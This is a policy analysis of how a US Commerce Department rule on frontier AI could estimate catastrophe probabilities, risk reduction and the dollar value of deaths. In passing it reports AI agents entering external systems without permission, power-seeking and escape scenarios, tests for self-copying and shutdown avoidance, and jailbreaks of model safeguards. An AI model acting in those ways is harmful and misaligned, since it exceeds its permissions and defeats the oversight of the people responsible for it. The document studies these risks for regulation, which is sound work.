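| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, such as more than $1 trillion | 65% |
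| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The total is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives 1.6 percent, while raising each by ten points (and the last to 100 percent) gives almost 13 percent. Few people could defend choosing 40 rather than 50 percent on a question like the third, yet modest changes of this kind at every step move the total by a factor of eight. Carlsmith notes that he is assigning subjective probabilities to imprecise claims.

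The model also fits the extinction tier poorly. It covers only power-seeking AI, so including other risks, such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen, would raise the total. Excluding cases in which humanity permanently loses power but survives would lower the figure for extinction. Other published estimates vary far more than any adjustment of Carlsmith's steps would suggest. Among those Hadshar lists, the philosopher Toby Ord's 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 is 20,000 times Fodor's 0.0005 percent for extinction by the same year.

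Even so, six disputed numbers are more useful to an agency than one. A company that objects to the total would have to name the step it rejects, and Commerce could look for evidence on that step. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) takes this approach by matching Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, including whether some AI systems will know if they are in training or in use. Researchers can test such a claim with actual models.

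Researchers at SaferAI, which studies AI risk, have built models closer to what a regulatory impact analysis needs, but for a smaller kind of harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine types of cyberattack. For each type, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Multiplying these gives the expected yearly damage. With invented numbers, 100 groups that each make five attempts a year, succeed 2 percent of the time and do $3 million of damage per success would cause $30 million of expected damage a year. If AI raised each of the first three factors by half, that would rise to about $101 million.

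The team first estimated each factor for attackers with little or no AI, using case histories and threat data. It then estimated how the factors would change as AI models scored better on two standard sets of hacking tasks. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the nine attack types in two rounds, with a discussion in between, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates at larger scale. The team then sampled thousands of combinations from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of total damage. In seven of the nine risk models, AI systems available at the time already raised the risk. Murray and colleagues describe the general procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

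The form of these models makes them the most usable for Commerce, because they compare a world with AI to one without it and give results in dollars per year, with a range. But they still depend on judgment. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) acknowledges that early AI risk models must rely heavily on experts because precedents are lacking, and notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, also uses expert estimates. Murray's experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. They also disagreed more as the AI's tasks got harder, so their estimates were least certain for very capable AI, the main focus of the example rule. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

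### Near misses

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses another method to estimate the probability of very rare events. Since 1979 its staff have studied precursors, which are incidents that could have led to a damaged reactor core if other things had also gone wrong. They enter a real incident, such as a failed pump, in a model of that plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. They count the incident as a precursor if that chance was at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. The commission put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

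In 2026, AI developers disclosed several incidents in which their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) accessed external computer systems without permission. Commerce could treat these incidents as precursors to a catastrophe. The yearly probability of a catastrophe by this route is roughly the number of incidents per year multiplied by the chance that any given incident becomes one. If there were four incidents a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the yearly probability would be about 1 in 25,000.

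The weak point in this estimate is the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers know which pumps, valves and generators keep a fault from becoming a meltdown, and they have failure rates for most of them, but nobody has a comparable list for an escaped AI agent. With four incidents a year, a chance of 1 in 1,000 per incident would give a yearly probability of 1 in 250, and a chance of 1 in 10 million would give 1 in 2.5 million. The count of incidents is also unreliable, because it rises when developers look harder or disclose more, and the models involved may be out of use within a year, whereas a reactor runs for decades. A plot to make a pathogen might also not be preceded by any incident to count.

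Commerce could still use the incidents as evidence about individual steps in a scenario model. Before they happened, a critic could reasonably have questioned whether an AI agent would ever enter another organization's systems without permission, but this has now happened. The example rule's incident reports would eventually give Commerce a better count, but too late for the analysis that has to justify the rule.

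### Capability tests

Developers and governments test whether models can do dangerous things, such as find software flaws or plan work with pathogens. These tests measure the ability to cause harm, but people often mistake the results for probabilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute scores the feasibility of laboratory protocols that AI models write. NDTV Profit reports that scores for bacteriology protocols passed the institute's threshold of five on a ten-point scale during 2025 and came close to nine by 2026. Converting such a score into an annual probability of an epidemic requires knowing how many people would try, whether they could get past the model's safeguards, and whether they could carry out the work.

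Suppose ten people a year try to cause a mass-casualty outbreak and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The yearly probability of an outbreak is then about 1 in 1,000. If an AI model doubled each person's chance, the yearly probability would be about 1 in 500. A good test, preferably one in which novices work with and without the model, could help Commerce estimate how much the model raises each person's chance. To estimate how many people try, Commerce would need intelligence and police records, and even those would be sparse.

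Test results may be the evidence most likely to bring the two camps closer. In its 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics gave little weight to theory but said they would respond to a demonstration, and concerned participants would worry less if years passed without one. On average, though, learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the camps by only about 1.2 points.

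### From a probability by 2100 to a yearly one

The example rule costs $2 billion a year, so the calculations need a yearly probability to set beside it. The usual conversion assumes a constant hazard, meaning the same chance every year as long as the catastrophe has not happened. If that chance is *h*, the probability of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, so the probability *P* of a catastrophe within those years is:

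*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ, which gives *h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

The tournament's forecasts closed at the end of October 2022, about 78 years before the end of 2100. For the superforecasters, *P* is 0.0038 and *h* is 0.000049, or about 1 in 20,500. For the AI experts, *P* is 0.03 and *h* is 0.00039, or about 1 in 2,600. The example rounds these to 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,500 a year for its lower and higher baseline probabilities of extinction. It has no corresponding probabilities for 1,000 or 1 million US deaths because none of these panels asked about exactly those numbers of deaths.

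The participants did not themselves believe in a constant hazard. They also gave forecasts for 2030 and 2050, and applying the same formula to each interval gives these yearly rates:

| Period | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 |

These rates are rough because they come from differences between group medians, but the pattern is clear enough. Both groups expected very little risk before 2030. After that, the superforecasters' rate keeps rising, while the experts' rate peaks before 2050 and then falls somewhat. In the two decades after 2030, the constant rate of 1 in 20,000 is more than three times the superforecasters' yearly risk, while the experts' constant rate is about a quarter below theirs. Using constant rates therefore makes the two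 groups look closer together than they are in the first decades of a rule that starts in 2029.

A rising hazard makes sense if the danger comes from systems that do not exist yet. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent when told to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that can cheaply substitute for human labor) arrives by 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster expects general AI, under the Institute's own definition, by 2047. The hazard could later fall if developers learn to control these systems or defenses improve. A real analysis should use a separate rate for each period, but the example keeps constant rates for simplicity.

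### Newer forecasts

Both inputs rest on forecasts from a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table adds newer figures, converted the same way, counting from the date of each forecast.

| Forecast | Event | Probability | Constant yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023, skeptics | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 1 in 65,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023, concerned group | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 1 in 350 |
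| Portfolio, on AI Impacts' December 2024 survey | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date given | 10% | Cannot convert |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts, slow AI progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 3,700 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts, rapid AI progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% | 1 in 700 |

The 2026 figures come from a survey the institute ran between May 19 and June 10. They are for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, not for extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' figure for extinction was a quarter of their figure for such a catastrophe. If the same ratio held in 2026, the newer panel's forecasts would imply an extinction risk by 2100 of between 0.5 percent (slow progress) and 2.5 percent (rapid progress), or between about 1 in 15,000 and 1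 in 2,900 a year. Both annual rates are within the range the example uses. The ratio may well have changed, and the panels had different members, but the 2022 inputs do not look obviously out of date.

Other recent figures are higher. The AI Impacts median doubled between 2023 and 2024. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. That is about 1 in 95 a year, or about 26 times the example's higher input. But Hinton also said that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, and Commerce could hardly base a rule on one scientist's interview remark.

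Forecasters agree much more closely about smaller disasters. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 percent, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly a one in three chance by 2035. Superforecasters are slightly more worried than experts about such an event, though less worried about extinction. The closer agreement would make it easier for Commerce to defend a baseline probability for a modest disaster, but the survey cannot supply a figure for the 1,000-death tier because its question does not separate deaths from damage.

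### Information quality and peer review

An agency also has to show that its numbers meet federal information standards. OMB's 2002 guidelines under the Information Quality Act of 2000 require agencies to ensure the objectivity, usefulness and integrity of what they publish, and to let affected people request corrections. The guidelines set a higher standard for "influential" information, which has a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. An estimate that supports a $2 billion rule would qualify as influential.

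For influential information, an agency must explain its data and methods well enough for a qualified outsider to reproduce the analysis. Commerce could probably do this for a forecasting panel by publishing the questions, the anonymous answers, the rules for choosing participants and the calculations. Anyone could then check that the median was 3 percent, but this would not show that the estimate was right.

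Under the guidelines, agencies that analyze health and safety risks should also adopt or adapt standards from the Safe Drinking Water Act. Those standards call for the best available peer-reviewed science, a central estimate of the risk, upper and lower bounds, and a description of the main uncertainties. A range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,500 a year, with the reasons for the disagreement, would meet these standards better than a single number. The cyberattack models would be the hardest source to defend, since a developer requesting a correction could quote the modelers' own advice against using the exact figures. Test results that companies keep secret would also be difficult to use, because an agency that cannot release its data must run especially rigorous checks on the results and describe them.

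OMB's peer review bulletin, issued in December 2004, also requires independent review. Its strictest rules apply to "highly influential scientific assessments", which include those that could have an effect of more than $500 million in a year and those that are novel, controversial or precedent-setting. Commerce's estimate would meet all these criteria. The bulletin exempts regulatory impact analyses that go through White House review, but not their underlying data and models, so Commerce would need outside reviewers for its probability model.

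The reviewers must have relevant expertise, hold a balanced range of views and be free of conflicts of interest. For an assessment of this kind, they generally cannot work for the agency. Commerce would have to publish their report and its own written response. Finding reviewers may be difficult because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies the rule covers or own shares in them. Others work for groups that campaign for regulation. Experts in forecasting, nuclear safety and insurance could fill some of the places, since much of the review would concern method.

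Earlier journal review would help only partly. The 2022 tournament has appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, and AI Impacts' 2023 survey in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. But a journal's referees judge whether a study is sound, while Commerce's reviewers would have to judge whether it can support a yearly probability for a particular rule. The bulletin's definition of a scientific assessment covers work that uses professional judgment to bridge gaps in the evidence, so Commerce could satisfy the bulletin with an honest range even if the reviewers disagreed about where in that range the true probability lies.

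Executive Order 14303, which President Trump issued in May 2025, may be harder to satisfy. It tells agencies to be open about how likely their scenarios are, and not to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" ones unless the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent to the decision. Opponents of the rule would say that an extinction risk of 1 in 20,000 a year fits that description. Commerce could answer that a statute written to prevent catastrophic AI risk makes the scenario pertinent, but it would want to state the probability prominently and show its results for the smaller tiers separately.

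Recruiting a panel, running several rounds and completing peer review could easily take a year, twice the 180 days that the FRONTIER Act would allow for some of its rules. An agency head may waive or defer peer review for a compelling reason, and a statutory deadline might count as one. If Commerce did so, it would publish the most disputed number in its analysis before any independent expert had checked it.

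## Estimating how much of the risk the rule would remove

Commerce can count only the harm its rule prevents as a benefit, so it has to estimate the attributable risk reduction, which is the part of the baseline probability that the rule itself removes. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year and a rule removes a thousandth of that risk, the yearly probability falls by 1 in 100,000. If another rule addresses a danger of only 0.01 percent a year but removes half of it, the yearly probability falls by 5 in 100,000. The second rule removes five times as much risk, although the danger it addresses is a hundred times smaller.

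### The attribution formula

The attributable risk reduction *R* is a product of five terms:

*R* = *p* × *c* × *k* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

Here *p* is the baseline probability. The table gives the other factors, their values in the example, and the share of the total risk that remains after each multiplication.

| Factor | Meaning | Example value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c*, coverage | Share of the risk that comes from models the rule covers | 0.6 | 60% |
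| *k*, compliance | Share of that risk from developers who follow the rule | 0.9 | 54% |
| *e*, effectiveness | Share of the risk that the required measures remove when developers follow them | 0.1 | 5.4% |
| *d*, displacement | Share of the removed risk that reappears among uncovered developers | 0.3 | 3.8% |

The example rule removes about 3.8 percent of the risk. This reduces the annual probability of extinction by about 1.9 in a million if the baseline is 1 in 20,000 a year, and by about 15 in a million if the baseline is 1 in 2,500 a year.

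Halving coverage, compliance or effectiveness halves the result, but some factors are far more uncertain than others. Even perfect compliance would raise the result by only about a ninth. Effectiveness, however, could plausibly be as low as 0.02 or as high as 0.3, and displacement as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.6. With low effectiveness and high displacement, the rule would remove 0.4 percent of the risk. With high effectiveness and low displacement, it would remove almost 15 percent. These results differ by a factor of 34, whereas the two baseline probabilities differ by a factor of eight, so Commerce would probably learn more by studying safeguards for a year than by asking experts about extinction for another year.

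The factors also differ between severity tiers. An attacker might kill a thousand people with the help of an older or smaller model that the rule does not cover, while a system able to kill everyone would more likely be among the most capable of its time. The coverage estimate should therefore be lower for the 1,000-death tier than for the extinction tier.

### How much of the risk comes from covered models

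The example rule does not cover Chinese developers or people who download open-weight models, whose weights have been published by their developers. How much this matters depends on how far Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, measures the lag with an index that combines many tests of ability. It found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares models on hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a later figure for hacking.

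| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese models behind US ones, all abilities | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models behind closed ones, all abilities | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Open models behind closed ones, hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open models behind closed ones, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

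These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers can train toward tests they can see. CAISI, the AI testing center within Commerce, judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models, though probably the best open model when it came out. AISI also warns that open models may not repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. However, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the best US and Chinese models. A gap in scores does not translate directly into months, so the Stanford figure can be consistent with a lag of half a year.

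Commerce could turn a lag into a coverage factor by estimating the share of each danger that the rule could reach, then averaging those shares, weighted by how likely each danger is. Suppose a new capability would let terrorists cause mass deaths until defenders catch up, which takes two years, and open models gain the capability after six months. Terrorists would have to use a covered model for the first six months but could use an uncovered one for the other 18 months, so the rule could reach about a quarter of this risk. Suppose the other main danger is a frontier system escaping its developer's control, and 95 percent of this danger comes from covered US developers. If the two dangers are equally likely, coverage is the average of 0.25 and 0.95, or 0.6.

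The estimated coverage of 0.6 would fall to about 0.43 if misuse were three times as likely as loss of control. If defenders also needed five years, it would fall to about 0.31.

The rule would also miss capable models trained with less computing than its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained its open model Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a seventeenth of the threshold. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's training at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, in an estimate it labels speculative. If that is right, the rule would not have covered the best model of August 2025. As developers learn to train good models with less computing, the rule's coverage will shrink unless Commerce revises the definition.

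Current federal policy also has a gap in its coverage of open models. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but has reportedly left out open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Whether developers comply

Compliance is probably the easiest factor to estimate, because the rule covers only a few large companies and Commerce can check whether each filed its reports and hired an auditor. But Commerce should weight each company by the risk its models pose. If one of ten covered developers ignores the rule, compliance is 0.9 when all ten pose equal risk, but only 0.5 when that developer poses half the total risk. A careless developer may well be more likely than the others both to build a dangerous model and to neglect the tests, so counting companies equally would tend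 to overstate compliance.

A company can also run every required test without trying hard to find problems. It has then complied on paper, so the weakness of its tests belongs in the effectiveness factor. Commerce could count poor testing under compliance instead, but should not count it under both.

### Whether testing and security work

A safety test prevents harm only if it leads someone to act differently. Testers have to find the danger, the developer or Commerce has to act on the finding, and the remedy has to work. If testers find half of the serious dangers, someone acts on half of those findings, and the remedy works in 40 percent of those cases, effectiveness is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.1.

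Governments have published some evidence on the first of these steps. CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking. AISI had a similar experience with earlier open models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, which refused a few tasks but complied when the testers tried again. Outside testers can evidently find weak safeguards. Neither institute could order Moonshot to fix them, but under the example rule Commerce could hold back a US model until its developer did so.

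Finding a weak safeguard is still easier than showing that a strong one prevents deaths. The most direct estimate for biological weapons comes from expert forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, either by accident or on purpose. The median expert's answer changed with the scenario:

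| Scenario | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The experts judged that the safeguards would remove 68 percent of the total risk in that scenario, and almost 90 percent of the part that AI added. Both figures are far above the example's 0.1, but the package goes well beyond the example rule. Developers would keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around their safeguards). Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Commerce could not credit its rule with the effect of a DNA law in other countries. It would have to ask the experts about each measure alone and then about the measures together, since a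 second safeguard does less when the first has already stopped most attackers.

Like the forecasters in the 2022 tournament, these experts underestimated AI progress. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

The benefit of securing model weights depends on how quickly open models catch up. If they reach the frontier's current abilities within about six months, someone who steals a frontier model gets those abilities only about six months before they would be freely available. In the example with a two-year period of danger, perfect security would therefore prevent at most a quarter of the misuse. Security is worth more if the lag is longer, or if the thief is a rival developer that would use the stolen model to build a more powerful one.

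### What a laboratory trial could measure

The best experiment on a single step toward catastrophe also shows how hard such steps are to measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use both the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

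Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). This is weak evidence that AI didn't help, because so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need nearly 900 people to have a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect that size.

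Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This allows a rough ceiling on what any safeguard could achieve against novices. If AI multiplies successes by *r*, then blocking all AI help would prevent a share 1 − 1/*r* of them:

- At *r* = 1.42, a perfect safeguard would prevent about 30 percent of successes.
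- At *r* = 2.62, it would prevent about 62 percent.
- At *r* = 0.74, AI help was making novices worse, and blocking it would raise the number of successes by about a third.

If the baseline probability counts every attack in which someone used AI, effectiveness on this route to catastrophe has the same ceiling. At the central estimate, a rule one-third as effective as a perfect safeguard would have an effectiveness of 0.1. The evidence cannot rule out an effectiveness of zero, and it concerns models now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against reading the result as a worst case for frontier models.

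Laboratory success is also only one step toward an epidemic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to suppose that 25 percent of participants in a repeat trial succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. A safeguard that eliminated the effect of AI would prevent 80 percent of laboratory successes but, by these estimates, remove only about 57 percent of the outbreak risk.

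The same respondents had predicted the original trial's results badly. Their median forecast for the AI group was a 27 percent success rate, and the virologists among them expected 40 percent. Superforecasters came closer, with 16 percent. Commerce should therefore ask people with good forecasting records, as well as specialists, how well safeguards would work, and treat a confident answer from either group with some suspicion.

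### What aviation can teach about audits and reporting

Other regulators have had to estimate the benefits of rules that work through audits and reports instead of a particular piece of equipment. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015) required airlines to have a formal system for finding and controlling hazards. To estimate the rule's benefits, the agency's analysts reviewed past accidents and asked which ones airlines could have mitigated with such a system. The initial analysis identified 172 accidents.

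Commerce cannot review past AI catastrophes, but it could apply the same method to the intrusions by AI agents that developers disclosed in 2026. For each incident, reviewers could estimate the chance that the example rule's tests, audits or security would have prevented it. If the average chance was 0.3, the rule's effectiveness against incidents of that kind would be 0.3.

This would be better than a number not based on any cases, but it has two weaknesses. Reviewers who already know how an incident happened tend to think that an audit would have caught it. And measures that stop small incidents may not stop catastrophes, which could involve more capable systems or a determined attacker. The FAA's method shares the first weakness, but the second is less serious for airlines because the FAA reviewed the same kind of accidents that the rule was meant to prevent.

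The effect of incident reporting on risk is even harder to estimate, because reports prevent nothing until somebody learns from them. US airlines make millions of flights a year with similar aircraft, so one crew's report of a fault can save another crew years later. AI developers replace their models within months, and a lesson about one model may not apply to the next. In both aviation and nuclear power, reporting also developed alongside better equipment and training, so analysts cannot tell from a fall in accidents after regulators introduced reporting how much the reports contributed. Commerce would probably do best to give reporting no benefit in its central estimate and describe its value in words, while still counting its cost.

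### Displacement to open models and foreign developers

When a covered model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker may turn to another one, which is easy and cheap. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. According to *Two Loops* (2026), a report from USCC, the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, most Chinese developers publish their weights and charge far less than global competitors. By then, users had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's open Qwen models.

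Commerce must not count open models twice. The coverage factor already leaves out attacks that would have used an open model anyway, so displacement should include only attackers who would have used a covered model but switch to an open one because of the rule. If the open model is 80 percent as useful for the attack, 80 percent of the risk that the rule removed for that attacker comes back.

Laboratory accidents are less likely than misuse to move elsewhere. If a US developer catches a dangerous flaw before a system escapes, that does not directly make a Chinese system more likely to escape. The example uses a displacement of 0.3, on the assumption that most of the misuse the rule prevents would move elsewhere but few of the accidents would.

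A developer could also move abroad to avoid the rule, but it would need to move its staff and computing capacity as well as its legal address, and the host government might impose its own rules. Commerce could remove most of the incentive to move by covering every large model offered to US customers, wherever its developer is based.

Some apparent displacement may also do good. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Commerce would need to estimate the net effect, which it cannot do from anecdotes about defense or tests of attack.

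### How the rule could increase the risk

Opponents of the rule could argue that it would help less careful developers abroad take the lead. If Chinese developers are seven months behind, their average lag up to December 2025, a three-month delay of a US model by Commerce could cut the US lead by more than 40 percent. Customers and investors might move to foreign companies, which would have more money to build powerful systems under weaker safety rules. If those companies create more risk than the rule removes at home, displacement is greater than 1 and the attributable risk reduction is negative.

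In the example, covered models account for 60 percent of the baseline risk and uncovered ones for 40 percent. Before accounting for displacement, the rule removes 5.4 percent of the total risk. It therefore increases total risk if it raises the risk from uncovered developers by more than 13.5 percent, because 13.5 percent of 40 is 5.4. The next table shows how the result changes.

| Effect on risk from uncovered developers | Displacement | Effect on total risk | Change per year, lower baseline | Change per year, higher baseline |
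|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 5% | −0.37 | −7.4% | −3.7 in a million | −30 in a million |
| No change | 0 | −5.4% | −2.7 in a million | −22 in a million |
| Rises about 4% (the example) | 0.3 | −3.8% | −1.9 in a million | −15 in a million |
| Rises 13.5% | 1 | None | None | None |
| Rises 20% | 1.48 | +2.6% | +1.3 in a million | +10 in a million |

A higher baseline probability increases the benefit of a good rule and the harm of a bad one. It cannot make a bad rule good, but greater effectiveness can. If the required measures removed 30 percent of the risk instead of 10, the risk from uncovered developers would have to rise by about 40 percent to cancel the benefit. A rule is most likely to backfire if it slows US developers without making their models much safer.

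Supporters of the rule could reply that US requirements often influence what foreign companies do. A developer that wants American customers may accept American tests, much as US developers already test models for the European market under the EU AI Act. The US government could also more easily ask other governments for similar rules if it had its own. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, is a small example of governments cooperating. If such influence lowered the risk from uncovered developers by only 5 percent, the rule would remove nearly twice as much risk as in the example, as the table's first row shows.

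Market access gives the United States much less influence over open models, because anyone can download the weights without buying anything from the developer. Commerce could impose conditions on US cloud companies that host a foreign model, but not on a terrorist who runs a copy abroad. The reply is therefore weaker for open foreign models than for closed ones, and most of the models that USCC describes as spreading fastest are open.

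The argument about foreign rivals also depends on how they keep up. Some may do so partly by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. If so, delaying the release of a US model would delay its imitators too, and the US lead would shrink by less than three months. If rivals instead make their own discoveries, the lead could shrink by the full three months.

Commerce would do better to estimate displacement separately for each part of the rule. Securing weights probably slows foreign rivals by denying them models they could steal, so its displacement may be negative. Testing delays developers little if they do it during training. The power to delay releases is the part most likely to help rivals. Its displacement would depend on how often and for how long Commerce delayed releases, and the agency could limit both in the text of the rule.

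## Putting a dollar value on mass death and extinction

Once Commerce has estimated how much risk its rule removes, it needs a dollar value for the deaths the rule would prevent. Agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, expressed per death avoided. Economists developed it for dangers such as car crashes and factory accidents. Agencies can apply it to 1,000 deaths without much trouble, and probably to a million, but extinction strains several of its assumptions.

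### Where the $14 million comes from

People often trade money against small risks of dying, and wages are the main evidence of how they do so. Suppose 10,000 roofers each face an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and each earns $1,400 a year more than similar workers in safer trades. On average, the extra risk will kill one of them each year, and together they earn an extra $14 million for taking it, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $14 million. Separating pay for danger from pay for skill or unpleasant work is hard, so economists compare many workers across many jobs. Other studies look at what buyers pay for safer cars, or ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk.

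EPA illustrates the last method with 100,000 people who would pay an average of $100 each to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for one fewer expected death. EPA adds that this is not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. That limit becomes important when valuing extinction.

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page updated in March 2026, gives a VSL of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses $14.1 million for deaths avoided in 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). HHS assumes people will pay more for safety as their incomes rise, so its central figure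 grows by about 1.1 percent a year after inflation and reaches $15.6 million in 2035. The example rounds the VSL to $14 million and keeps it fixed.

A single VSL gives the same value to a death at 20 and a death at 80. An agency can instead count the years of life lost. HHS divides its VSL by 23.1, the remaining years of a 40-year-old discounted at 3 percent, and gets $611,000 a year. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026), the Vanderbilt economist W. Kip Viscusi has new estimates of $600,000 to $800,000 from labor-market data. If an epidemic killed mostly old people, who lost eight discounted years each, a death would be valued at about $4.9 million using the HHS figure, roughly a third of the VSL. The choice of method would matter much less for extinction, since the victims would be people of all ages.

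Circular A-4 encourages agencies to consider showing both measures. Adjusting the VSL itself for age is more controversial. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that in February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission went back to using one value for everyone, after valuing children's lives at twice the adult rate since 2024.

### EPA's decision to stop valuing deaths

EPA has largely abandoned the practice. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (January 2026) reported that the agency would no longer put a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses avoided by cutting fine soot and ozone, because it considered its past figures too uncertain. EPA first omitted these values in a rule on gas turbines, and said it would not resume calculating them until it was "confident enough in the modeling".

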